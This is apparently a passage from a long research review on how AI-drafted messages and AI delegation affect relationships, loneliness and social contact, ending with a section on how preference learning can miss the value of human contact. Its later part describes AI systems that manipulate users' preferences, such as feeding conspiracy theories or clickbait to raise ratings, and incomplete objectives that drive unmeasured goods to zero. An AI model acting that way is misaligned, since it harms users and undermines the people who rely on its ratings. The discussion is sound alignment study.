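The formula for help from people online was almost the same, with 0.25 for sincere effort and 0.32 for subjectivity. Several experiments have since found that people object to a human helper about as much as to an AI.

In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu and colleagues at Ohio State University gave 208 people a scenario involving a close friend. Vice reports that the friend was called Taylor, and that the participant needed emotional support, had fallen out with a colleague or had a birthday coming up. Taylor replied alone, with an AI's help or with another person's help. When Taylor had used AI, participants thought Taylor had made less effort, and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it. The effects of help from another person did not differ significantly from those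 of AI help, though the study could have missed a modest difference between the two because it split the participants between nine versions of the story.

In *The illusion of empathy*, participants rated how authentic a message seemed, then learned who had written it and rated the same message again. The average score fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the writer was an AI and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was an unknown person, but rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when it was a friend. People seem to have wanted the message to come from their friend rather than from a stranger or an AI.

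Managers may be an exception. In four studies, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found that leaders were reluctant to let an AI handle conversations with their employees, largely because they felt their role required them to show care. This reluctance did not extend to delegation in general. The results could differ from Taylor's because a manager's deputy is a person who can respond to the employee, whereas Taylor's helper only worked on the wording. However, these studies also asked the person delegating, not the person they would be dealing with.

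### Guilty senders

Using AI to write a personal message can also make the sender feel guilty. Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026), in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous*, report five experiments in which people imagined sending loved ones messages such as birthday cards, love letters and emails of appreciation. They felt guiltier when an AI had written the message than when they had written it themselves. They felt just as guilty when a friend had secretly written it. They felt less guilty if the message never reached anyone, or if it was for an acquaintance.

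People felt no guilt about buying a card with a printed message, since everybody knows the buyer didn't write it. Givi and colleagues conclude that senders feel guilty about taking credit for someone else's words, and Hass (2026), in *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, also attributes the guilt to feeling dishonest.

If that is right, telling the recipient about the AI should relieve the sender's guilt. But it doesn't seem to improve the recipient's view of the sender much. In Claessens's experiments, recipients thought less of senders who used AI even when they were completely open about it. An assistant that added "written with AI" to every birthday message might therefore make its user feel less guilty but weaken the friendship somewhat.

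### How a note shows that someone cares

Signalling theory, which economists and biologists developed separately in the 1970s, offers one explanation for why effort matters to the person who receives a note. A claim that anyone can make without effort is weak evidence, since people who don't mean it can make it too. An action is better evidence if someone who was pretending wouldn't bother to do it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for actions that show others what is going on in someone's mind, and argue that AI weakens these proofs by making them easy to produce.

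In an example with invented numbers, a widow has 200 acquaintances, 100 of whom care about her. Condolence notes are hard to write, so 90 of those who care send one, and only 20 of the others do. Then everybody gets an AI assistant that will draft a note in seconds. Now 95 of those who care send one, and so do 85 of the others.

| | Without assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from people who care | 90 | 95 |
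| Notes from people who don't | 20 | 85 |
| Chance that someone who wrote cares | 90/110 = 82% | 95/180 = 53% |
| Chance that someone who didn't write cares | 10/90 = 11% | 5/20 = 25% |

Before she opens her post, the chance that any given acquaintance cares is 50 percent. Without assistants, a note raises it to 82 percent. With assistants, it raises it only to 53 percent, so the widow gets far more notes and learns very little from each. The people who care have not changed at all, and most of them may have written every word themselves. Their notes are worse evidence because so many other people can now send similar ones. (Silence still tells her something, since not writing is rarer when writing is easy.)

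Something like this has happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) used data from an online platform where workers write proposals to employers. Before language models, proposals that workers spent longer on tended to give employers a stronger signal. Proposals written with the platform's AI tool gave stronger signals on average, but those that took more effort tended to give weaker ones. Effort also became less predictive of the signal in proposals written without the tool. Unlike these employers, though, a widow is mostly not choosing between strangers.

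An apology or a note can also show that its writer knows something. To apologise well, you have to show that you understand what you did and why it hurt. A condolence note that mentions the time the husband got lost driving to his own retirement party must come from someone who knew him or had heard the story. An assistant given only a one-line instruction could not include that detail. Notes with private details should therefore hold their value for longer than generic ones, though less so as assistants get access to years of their users' messages and photographs.

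The theory also predicts that the loss should be small between people who already trust each other. If the widow is 95 percent sure that her oldest friend cares, then at the same rates of writing, a message from the friend would raise that to 99 percent without assistants and to nearly 96 percent with them. Yet people felt guiltier about using AI to write to those they were close to. Guilt is the sender's feeling, not the recipient's, but it suggests that effort matters as more than evidence of caring. People may value the half hour a friend spent on them, as they value a present, even when they already knew the friend cared.

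### What if nobody suspects?

In most of the experiments above, the relationships are imaginary and the researchers tell participants that someone used AI. Neither is usually true in real life, where a sender has good reason not to mention using it.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, compared how people react to a message when they are and aren't told whether AI wrote it. They asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a close friend, feedback from a colleague or one of two job applications. ChatGPT had written all of them. The researchers told one group that Alex wrote the email alone, another that AI generated all of it, and a third that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness.

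People who believed that an AI had written the email rated Alex 1.33 points lower on average than those who believed Alex had written it all. That gap, 1.69 standard deviations, is very large for a psychology experiment. But people who were told nothing about AI rated Alex just as highly as those who believed Alex had written it all. People who were told that either Alex or an AI could have written it rated Alex only 0.26 points lower. That is about a fifth of the full gap, as if they thought there was a one-in-five chance that Alex had used AI.

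These people had good reason to be more suspicious, since 46 percent of them had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. They were even less suspicious of people they knew, guessing on average that 25 percent of their friends, relatives and close colleagues did so every week, compared with 32 percent of Americans.

The widow in the illustration would therefore probably go on reading each note as if there were an 82 percent chance that its sender cared, when the chance had dropped to 53 percent. She would be happier than if she knew about the assistants, but more often wrong about who would turn up if she needed help. The survey is from November 2024, and suspicion may have grown since then. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that six in ten users of dating apps believe they have read a message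 written by AI.

Unsuspected help can even bring people closer. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. The researchers randomly chose who would see "smart replies", short suggested responses that the user could send with a tap. Nobody knew whether their partner had them. The random assignment let the researchers estimate the effect of using smart replies separately from differences between people who like to use them and people who don't. People felt closer to partners who used more smart replies and thought those partners were more cooperative.

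By contrast, people who thought their partner was using a lot of smart replies found the partner less cooperative and felt less close to them, whether or not the partner had used any. Some people may have suspected smart replies because their partner seemed cold. People were also poor at guessing how much their partner used them, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use.

This is better evidence than a story about Taylor because real people were talking to each other. But they were strangers who talked for about seven minutes, and smart replies made up only 14 percent of the messages. Hohenstein and colleagues think the benefit came from the cheerful tone of the suggestions, and in a second experiment, conversations became more negative when the suggestions were negative. People welcome a little extra cheerfulness from a stranger, but this tells us hardly anything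 about how a wife would feel on learning that her husband had picked his kindest messages from a list of suggested replies.

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) also counts against a general penalty. It found that believing AI might have helped write a text message did not change how people read its tone. What they think of the sender is a different question, because someone can find a message friendly and still resent how it was written.

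### Finding the words

Some people use AI because they care but don't know what to say. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which an AI suggested improvements while people replied to someone who needed emotional support. Their replies expressed more empathy than those of a control group, and those who had found it hardest to respond with empathy gained the most. Without help, they might have sent a clumsy message or none at all. The widow's table includes five people like this, who cared about her but wrote only once they had help.

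In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants saw another person's use of AI for communication advice as a sign of effort. One of them, Kelly, learned that her mother had been asking an AI how to talk to her. "I almost wanted to cry right then," she said, because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her. Her mother had made more effort because of the AI. All the participants had used AI for this kind of advice themselves, so they may have been unusually sympathetic. Even so, a few found it insincere, and one called it perfunctory.

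Romantic partners seem less accepting. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) looked at accounts of people using AI to write to their partners. Many of these users thought a message was authentic if the feeling was theirs, whoever chose the words. Some partners were touched that the user had tried to get the message right, but far more reacted badly when told, and some saw it as a betrayal. People may be more likely to write about a disclosure that ended in an argument, so these accounts probably exaggerate how often disclosure goes badly.

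The difference between Kelly's mother and these partners may be what the AI did for them. Kelly's mother asked for advice, which she then had to act on, while a boyfriend who pastes in an AI-written message leaves out the part his girlfriend thought she was getting. The love-letter experiments make this less certain, since participants also gave lower ratings to people who used AI only for ideas and feedback.

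### Will people stop minding?

Attitudes could soften as more people use AI for personal tasks. Blockchain Research Lab cites a survey in which 26 percent of single Americans had used AI to help with their dating lives, more than four times the share a year earlier. Some evidence from workplaces suggests that familiarity helps. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports experiments in which frequent users of AI were less likely to think other users were lazy. But people who already approve of AI are also more likely to use it, so this doesn't prove that using it changed their minds.

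Attitudes toward AI drafts might come to resemble attitudes toward printed cards. People don't usually feel guilty about sending a printed card, because both sender and recipient know what it is. If AI drafts became as ordinary, senders might stop feeling guilty and recipients might stop thinking them lazy. Recipients would still learn less from each note. The 53 percent in the illustration depends only on who writes, so it would stay the same even if nobody disapproved.

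People might then look for other signs of care. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) predicts that handwritten notes and stumbling apologies will gain value, and warns that everyone may have to keep expressing more warmth to make the same impression. Turning up in person would also work, so a grandson whose texts no longer count for much might have to visit. In an interview in Scientific American's *Why Some Apologies Feel Hollow*, a researcher describes two students who owe someone an apology. One makes a special trip to that person's class, and the other waits until they next happen to meet. People think the student who made the trip is sorrier, although the trip adds nothing to the words.

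That could be good for his grandmother and hard on a grandson who lives 300 miles away and works weekends. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that costly signals can be wasteful and put some people at a disadvantage, so losing one is occasionally an improvement. Handwritten condolence notes, for example, have always made people who write easily look good. A friend with dyslexia who cared just as much but put off writing until it was too late looked indifferent.

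## Do assistants reduce contact between people?

When an assistant drafts a birthday message, the user still contacts another person. But many other tasks involve talking to people only because the user needs something from them, and if an assistant can provide it, the conversation may never happen. There are two plausible but opposite predictions about how this affects people's social lives.

One is that assistants save people time, and people spend some of it with each other. The other is displacement, meaning that people lose contact because a technology now meets the need that brought them together. Both could happen in the same errand. Suppose the grandson's refill used to take him 40 minutes a month, with 25 minutes on hold and 15 minutes talking to his grandmother. The effect of delegating it would be:

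*change in contact = (time saved × share of it spent with people) − contact the task provided*

With an assistant, he saves all 40 minutes but loses the 15 minutes of conversation. If he spends 20 of the saved minutes with friends or family, he has five more minutes of contact than before, although it may not be with his grandmother. If he spends fewer than 15, he has less contact than before. For a task he always did alone, such as a tax form, any saved time he spends with people is additional contact.

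### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which effect is larger. Between May and July 2026, the researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one day. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84 percent said they used it most often for productivity. Only about 3 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so few of these people were relying on it for company.

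Simply comparing heavy users with light users would have had the same problem as comparing homes with and without dishwashers. A lonely person may turn to ChatGPT because they have nobody else to ask.

Zhao and colleagues therefore assigned people at random, using a method called blocking. They sorted participants into blocks by how much they used AI and how old their accounts were, then randomised within each block. If 40 people were heavy users with old accounts, for example, about 20 would go into each group. Tossing a coin for each participant would probably have produced similar groups too, but it could by chance have put most of the heavy users in one group.

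The comparison group gave up AI for one day so that everyone in the study agreed to abstain and installed the same browser extension, which blocked 36 web addresses. If the comparison group had not abstained at all, only people in the other group would have been watching themselves for the effects of going without AI, and people who hated the idea would have had a reason to quit only that group.

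The table shows how the 14-day group changed compared with the one-day group. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differed from one another at the start.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
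| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 | Yes |

The effect on loneliness is small. If the two groups had started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would have ended up less lonely than one from the other group about 53 times in 100. The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but the difference grew significantly over the days, as you would expect if people took a while to find someone else to ask.

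The result for working time is also informative. If ChatGPT had been freeing hours that these people spent with others, giving it up should have made them work longer and socialise less. They did neither to any detectable extent, which counts against the time-saving prediction, at least over two weeks. (They may have got less done in the same hours.)

### Did seeing people make them less lonely?

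Zhao and colleagues tried to find out with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. They estimated how much the break had changed people's social lives after one week, then how closely social life at that point was related to loneliness at the end, allowing for people's starting points. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that seems to come from changes in social life. It was −0.054 for satisfaction with social contact and −0.025 for time spent socialising, or about half and a quarter of the overall effect. The two figures come from separate calculations and probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

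This analysis is weaker evidence than the table because the researchers randomised who gave up AI but not how satisfied people were with their social lives. A woman who made up with her sister in the first few days, for example, would be happier with her social life after a week and less lonely after two, whether or not she was using ChatGPT. Cases like hers strengthen the link between social satisfaction and loneliness, so the analysis exaggerates how much of the effect of giving up AI on loneliness is due to changes in social satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

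They also asked the 14-day group to describe in their own words how their social interactions had changed. About 42 percent of the comments described an improvement and another 42 percent reported little or no change, while 9 percent described mixed or worse interactions. Only 8 percent mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of displacement, and it is weak, though people may not notice or mention a few extra questions. Other factors were clearly involved too. In 9 percent of the comments, people said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they were spending less time on their devices, so AI had been taking up some of their time as well as saving it.

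The break's effect on loneliness did not depend on how much people used AI each day, so lost hours do not seem to be the whole explanation. People who had held their accounts longer benefited more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. That seems plausible, though people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

### Payment and dropouts

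People in the 14-day group could earn $80 for abstaining, while the others could earn $5.71. Participants knew what they were giving up and reported their own loneliness, and someone who has gone two weeks without a useful tool may want to believe it did them good. This is less worrying because the longer break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being, and anyone inclined to say that giving up AI had helped could easily have claimed to be in a better mood too. But the same result means that the extra contact didn't make people detectably happier.

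The difference in pay probably also explains why 26 percent of the one-day group failed to finish, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group. If the people with the most active social lives were the ones who dropped out, the one-day group would look lonelier than it was. But to produce the whole effect, the extra dropouts would need to have ended up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. That would be a large difference, so dropout probably explains at most part of the effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout in a different way.

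The lasting effect on loneliness is harder to interpret. People in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less two weeks later, which could explain it. But ChatGPT records, shared by about half of the original participants, showed no clear difference in use between the groups. Either people kept their new social habits while going back to ChatGPT, or their answers reflected how they now thought of themselves.

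The researchers recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on ChatGPT day to day would probably have refused, so the experiment can't show how giving it up would affect them. The experiment also covered every use of AI, and in mid-2026 these users mostly asked it for guidance and information. Agents that make phone calls might displace more contact between people than those uses do, or they might only reduce the time people spend on hold.

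### Questions that used to go to friends

*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how displacement might work. It draws on interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities, held between June and October 2024. Thirteen students described asking for or giving help that now passed through an AI. One said that a student who admits to struggling will probably be told, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead." Another put her classmates' questions into ChatGPT and sent back the answers. Although they thanked her warmly, she felt she had done nothing.

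One student had never used AI herself but couldn't avoid it, because the friends she asked for a hint sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Something similar may have limited what Zhao's participants could achieve by giving up AI on their own, since their friends and colleagues presumably still used it and may have passed some of their questions to a chatbot. If a whole class or office took a break together, the effect might be larger. It could also be smaller, because friends who save time with AI may be more willing to help the one person who has given it up.

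Students also lost contact they hadn't sought out. Courses used to have busy Discord group chats where people posted questions about homework. In one student's newer classes, the chats still existed but were nearly silent. Another student stopped browsing other people's questions once she started using ChatGPT more. A question in a group chat is useful to everyone who reads it, but a student who asks an AI privately has no reason to think about those readers. Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their community, such as more isolation.

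Some students knew what they were giving up. One missed the camaraderie of suffering through an assignment with a friend, but said that if ChatGPT could solve the problem, nobody was going to ask a friend. Asking takes time and is a little embarrassing, and he no longer thought the help was worth it.

Others were better off. A student who used to lose whole evenings to a single bug now spent more of that time programming, which he enjoyed. Another liked not having to be polite or judge whether someone was in a hurry. A shy student may ask an AI a question that she would never have dared to ask a person, in which case no conversation is lost.

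Hou and colleagues describe these changes as anecdotal. The interviewers also asked directly how AI had affected students' social lives, which encourages students to report an effect. Students who compared 2024 with a few years earlier were comparing it with the pandemic and its aftermath, when campus life was unusual for other reasons.

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). About half said they worked with their teams as much as before. Others said they now took questions to Claude first. One person sent it 80 to 90 percent of their questions, but was also asking far more than before. If they asked five times as many, the remaining 10 to 20 percent would be between half and all of the number they used to ask colleagues. A large share of questions can therefore move to an AI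 without an equally large fall in conversation between colleagues.

A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but added that they got better answers and learned faster. The junior staff chose to ask Claude and mostly gained from it, while the senior engineer lost contact with them without having chosen to, much like the grandmother. Some colleagues may have been glad to be interrupted less, and one employee was relieved not to be taking up other people's time.

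Anthropic's staff had some reason to be positive about Claude, because the company sells it and their answers were not anonymous. Their complaints are therefore more believable than their praise. But people with strong opinions may have been the most likely to respond, and few offices in 2025 used AI as heavily as Anthropic's.

### Spending the time saved

Saved time can bring people together only if they don't fill it with more work. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as building small tools and tidying up old code. For most kinds of task, they reported that the time they spent fell modestly and their output rose by more. Similarly, families washed more clothes once they had washing machines, though some of the time that appliances saved went to looking after relatives. Anthropic couldn't tell whether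 its staff were spending the rest of their saved time on other work, on supervising Claude or on life outside the office.

One engineer's account fits the time-saving prediction better. A job that used to take a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could now be done in a couple of hours, with colleagues in the room giving their reactions. The engineer and colleagues may have spent less time together overall, but more of that time working on the same thing.

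Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used Claude. Users who more often handed over whole tasks were more likely to expect AI to improve human interaction in their jobs over the next year. Asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, just over half of all respondents wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their work and leave them more free time or more room for meaning outside work.

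These answers favour the time-saving prediction, but they describe what people hope and expect, not what they did with the time they saved. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more and expect better results, although the pattern held when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude. Only 12 percent of respondents were women, so the survey provides little evidence about the people who do most of the kin work. Time diaries that recorded which tasks people delegated and what they did instead would be much better evidence.

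### Hot meals and frozen meals

Some of the contact that assistants remove is very slight. When the grandson's assistant rings the pharmacy, he also misses a short chat with the pharmacist. Psychologists call such exchanges minimal social interactions, and Zhao and colleagues cite several studies that link them to happiness and a sense of belonging. In one, by Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn, customers who chatted briefly with the person serving their coffee left in a better mood than customers who were as efficient as possible. The benefit is small, and it is unclear how many such exchanges a person can lose before it matters.

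They may matter more to someone who can't easily leave the house. Zhao's experiment measured loneliness only among the people using AI, not among the relatives and friends who might have heard from them more. A trial of home-delivered meals is closer to the grandmother's situation. In *More Than A Meal?* (2015), Kali Thomas, Ucheoma Akobundu and David Dosa studied 626 older Americans on waiting lists for Meals on Wheels, local programmes that bring food to people who have trouble shopping or cooking. They randomly assigned some to receive a fresh meal every weekday, some to receive a weekly box of frozen meals, and the rest to stay on the waiting list.

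Both kinds of delivery supplied five meals a week that met the same nutritional standards, but one involved five visits a week and the other only one. The trial therefore changed the amount of contact while keeping the meals nearly the same. An assistant makes a similar change when it arranges a refill without the family phone calls.

Brown University (2015) reports that after 15 weeks, people who received meals averaged 3.44 on a loneliness scale from zero to nine, compared with 4.17 for people still waiting. The scale showed no clear difference between daily and weekly delivery. One visit a week may provide most of the benefit, or people may feel less alone when somebody makes sure they have food, however it arrives.

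The two groups did differ on a more direct question. *More Than a Meal Pilot Research Study* (Thomas and Dosa, 2015), the full report on the trial, found that 77 percent of people with daily deliveries said the service helped them feel less lonely, compared with 65 percent of people with weekly ones. (Brown University announced that daily recipients were three times more likely to say so, which can't be literally true of 77 and 65 percent and probably refers to odds after statistical adjustment.) Daily recipients were also more likely to say that the meals made them feel safe at home. About half of those who explained why mentioned the delivery itself, for instance that a driver would find them if they fell. One person said that meeting the driver gave them a purpose in life.

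The direct question is the weaker measure, though. It named the meals programme, and in most places the programme's own staff did the interviews, so a grateful person might well have said yes. The sponsor was Meals on Wheels America, whose member programmes had traditionally delivered every day and were under pressure to switch to cheaper frozen boxes. About 35 percent of the frozen-meal group were missing from the final sample, compared with 19 percent of the daily group. On the loneliness scale, which didn't mention meals, the trial gives good evidence that deliveries help but little evidence that four more visits a week help further.

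A newer trial also found no benefit from a regular driver. *Designing medically tailored meal interventions* (Berkowitz, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared meals delivered by a dedicated driver with meals delivered by a commercial shipper, and loneliness scores were 7.1 and 6.8 respectively. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the data are compatible with drivers making people somewhat less or somewhat more lonely. The trial also compared feeding one person with feeding a whole household, so many participants presumably lived with other people, whereas 55 percent of those in the earlier trial lived alone.

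A much larger trial should give a clearer answer. *Evaluating effects of meal delivery on the ability of homebound older adults* describes a plan to compare two kinds of delivery among 2,300 people over six months. One group gets a weekday lunch from a driver or volunteer who talks with them and checks that they are well, and the other gets ten frozen meals every two weeks. The researchers will measure loneliness after three months. They will also examine whether the results depend on how people prefer to get their meals, since someone who would rather not answer the door every day may lose nothing when the visits stop. *What Is Driving the Need for Home-Delivered Meals?* (Thomas, Wright and Locher, 2025) described the trial as still enrolling.

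## Why can preference learning miss the value of doing a task?

The hot and frozen meals met the same nutritional standards, so a judge who considered only the food would have rated the two services equal. Preference learning can have a similar problem. It means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or corrections, and training an AI system to provide it. Its great strength is that people can often recognise a good answer even when they can't explain what makes it good. But their judgements cover only what they notice and think to count, so an assistant trained on them can miss the value of a phone call.

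### From comparisons to scores

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly.

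The people comparing answers, known as raters, needn't give any scores themselves. The reward model's scores come from their choices, through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

*chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

Here *e* is about 2.718. The chance is 50 percent if the two scores are equal, 73 percent if A is one point ahead, and 88 percent if A is two points ahead. During training, each comparison produces a penalty, which is small if the reward model gave a high chance to the rater's actual choice. An 88 percent chance gives a penalty of 0.13, and a 12 percent chance gives 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

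Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical paper with the same title as Lambert's book, points out that adding ten points to both would change nothing. This is a problem for delegated chores. Suppose a rater compares two texts to the grandmother, both written by the assistant. Whatever the family loses by not talking is the same for both texts, so it cancels out. The reward model would learn nothing about that loss, even if the rater cared about it a great deal.

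### The refill in numbers

Suppose the assistant can answer the grandson's request in two ways. It can handle everything, which saves him time worth 2 points, or it can prompt him to ring his grandmother, which saves no time but creates contact worth 1.5 points to each of them. These scores are invented.

| What the rater counts | Handling everything | Prompting him to call | Chance of preferring that the assistant handles everything |
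|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Time and the grandson's share of the contact | 2 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Time and both people's shares | 2 | 3 | 27% |

Every row describes the same family. If 1,000 raters count only time, about 880 of them will prefer full delegation, and the reward model will learn a gap of about 2 points in its favour. Adding 10,000 more raters who count only time would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show that full delegation is 1 point worse when the effects on both people are counted.

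Training can also turn a narrow preference into a fixed habit. In the middle row, 38 percent of raters would prefer the prompt, but full delegation still has the higher score. An assistant that always gave the highest-scoring answer would therefore never prompt anyone. (Developers usually limit how far this training can change the assistant's earlier behaviour, which softens the effect.)

If the contact were worth less than 1 point to each person, full delegation would be better even after counting both of them, and the prompt would just be a nuisance. When raters count only time, we can't tell from their ratings whether the contact is worth more or less than that to a given family.

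### What the rater doesn't see

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) mathematically model a person who values several things that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles down, everything missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of it remained, the robot could trade a little away for more of something in the objective.

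Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in its objective. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing can happen with just two goods. Suppose a family values convenience and contact equally, and the squares of the two amounts can't add up to more than 100, the limit used in the paper's example. With invented starting amounts, handing over more and more errands might look like this:

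| | Convenience | Contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| After handing over some errands | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| After handing over everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The family is better off at first and could reasonably conclude that the assistant is good for them. But if the assistant's objective counts only convenience, it has no reason to stop at that point.

Real families have more ways to avoid this outcome than the theorem allows. It assumes that the robot pursues a fixed objective to the limit, but a grandson can stop using the assistant or ring on Sundays anyway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger result, that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, also requires that the omitted good can fall far enough and that gains elsewhere can't make up for it. Contact with one grandson can only fall to zero, which may not be far enough. The model is therefore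 better evidence for the direction of an incomplete objective's effect on a family than for its size.

### The grandmother doesn't rate

The bottom row of the refill table can be reached only by counting the grandmother's share. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned if it acts on a reward function that differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans". The grandmother is surely a relevant human here, but a system that collects ratings from its users won't collect any from her.

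*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of the same problem. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers may accurately show what users would enjoy, but they leave out the copyright owners' claims.

Because the grandson loves his grandmother, he might consider what the task is worth to her, but Wheeler's survey found no detectable link between a task's effect on loved ones and how much of it people wanted to automate. The rater may also be someone else. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the comparison data for the most popular language models. A paid rater may know nothing about the grandmother beyond what is in the request. Even a rater who knew more might not consider her if told to choose the answer that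 best served the user.

### Losses that build up slowly

A single missed call does very little harm, because the two people can catch up next time. After 20 missed calls, they may have lost the habit of talking. A rater could correctly judge each missed call to be trivial and still overlook the loss of that habit.

According to Lambert, developers usually collect comparisons on the final exchange of a conversation, so raters judge a single moment. *RLHS* (2025) criticises a similar practice, in which users of customer-advice chatbots rate their satisfaction immediately, before they know how their decisions turn out. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI had more social contact, and that this difference grew over the fortnight. A rating of any single answer would not have shown that change.

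Judging an assistant over a longer period would help, but it would also give the assistant more time to change what users want and benefit from the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses clickbait as an example. A recommendation system that looks only one step ahead gains from clickbait because people click on it. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait because users eventually lose trust in the recommendations. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues found no length of time that reliably prevents both this short-sighted behavior and the risk that the system changes what users want for its own benefit.

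### Choosing in a hurry

Suppose that when the grandson has time to think, he counts both people's shares and so has only a 27 percent chance of choosing full delegation. At work on a busy Tuesday, the chance is 88 percent. A reward model trained on his Tuesday choices would represent full delegation as his preference.

Many preference-learning methods allow for mistakes, but treat them as random. A common version multiplies the gap between the scores by a number, β, that represents how reliably people choose what they prefer:

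*chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−β(score of A − score of B))*

This is the Bradley–Terry formula when β is 1, and it makes both options equally likely when β is 0. If haste only made the grandson less reliable, it could raise his chance of choosing full delegation from 27 percent to at most 50 percent. Under this formula, a chance of 88 percent is possible only if full delegation has the higher score.

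Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their best choices in systematic ways, not just at random. For instance, people may act out of habit to save the effort of planning when time is short. The researchers favour methods that allow for limits on time and attention and give more weight to choices people make after longer thought.

That seems right, but a considered answer can mislead too. The grandson may be giving the answer expected of a good grandson when he says he would rather ring, much as Oakley suspected that some housewives gave the socially acceptable answer. His choices alone can't show whether he means it, because a man who loves the calls but is always rushed could behave the same way as one who never much liked them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research showing that behaviour can't rule out even the absurd theory that people are trying to get what they want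 least.

### When the habit fades

After a year of delegation, the grandson may have stopped thinking about the calls. Suppose their value to him has fallen from 1.5 points to 0.5. If he counts only his own share, his chance of preferring full delegation rises from 62 to 82 percent. A company that retrained its reward model on his new choices would find a stronger preference for delegation, caused partly by the delegation itself.

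Carroll and colleagues modelled this problem with an AI that can change the preferences people use to judge it. In one example, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points when it shows him the first one. But seeing it makes him want more, so the system gains 100 points for each later one. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore show him conspiracy theories if it looks at least three steps ahead.

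Developers could instead keep using Bob's original preferences. That would protect him if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when they recorded his preferences, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Asking him again might not help, because by then he might ask for more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and found problems with all of them. One of the most cautious allows the AI to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. In some of their examples, that means the AI does nothing. This rule could exclude the whole arrangement if even one possible version of the grandson would rather have kept the calls.

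*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if developers aim only to satisfy the preferences people express, they can't tell a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want. But a preference can fade without any loss. Few people who bought a washing machine probably missed the washboard for long. The grandson may have realised that calls about tablets were dull and that he and his grandmother had better conversations on Sundays. His choices about the refill would look the same whether or not the change was a loss.

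### Newer ways of training assistants

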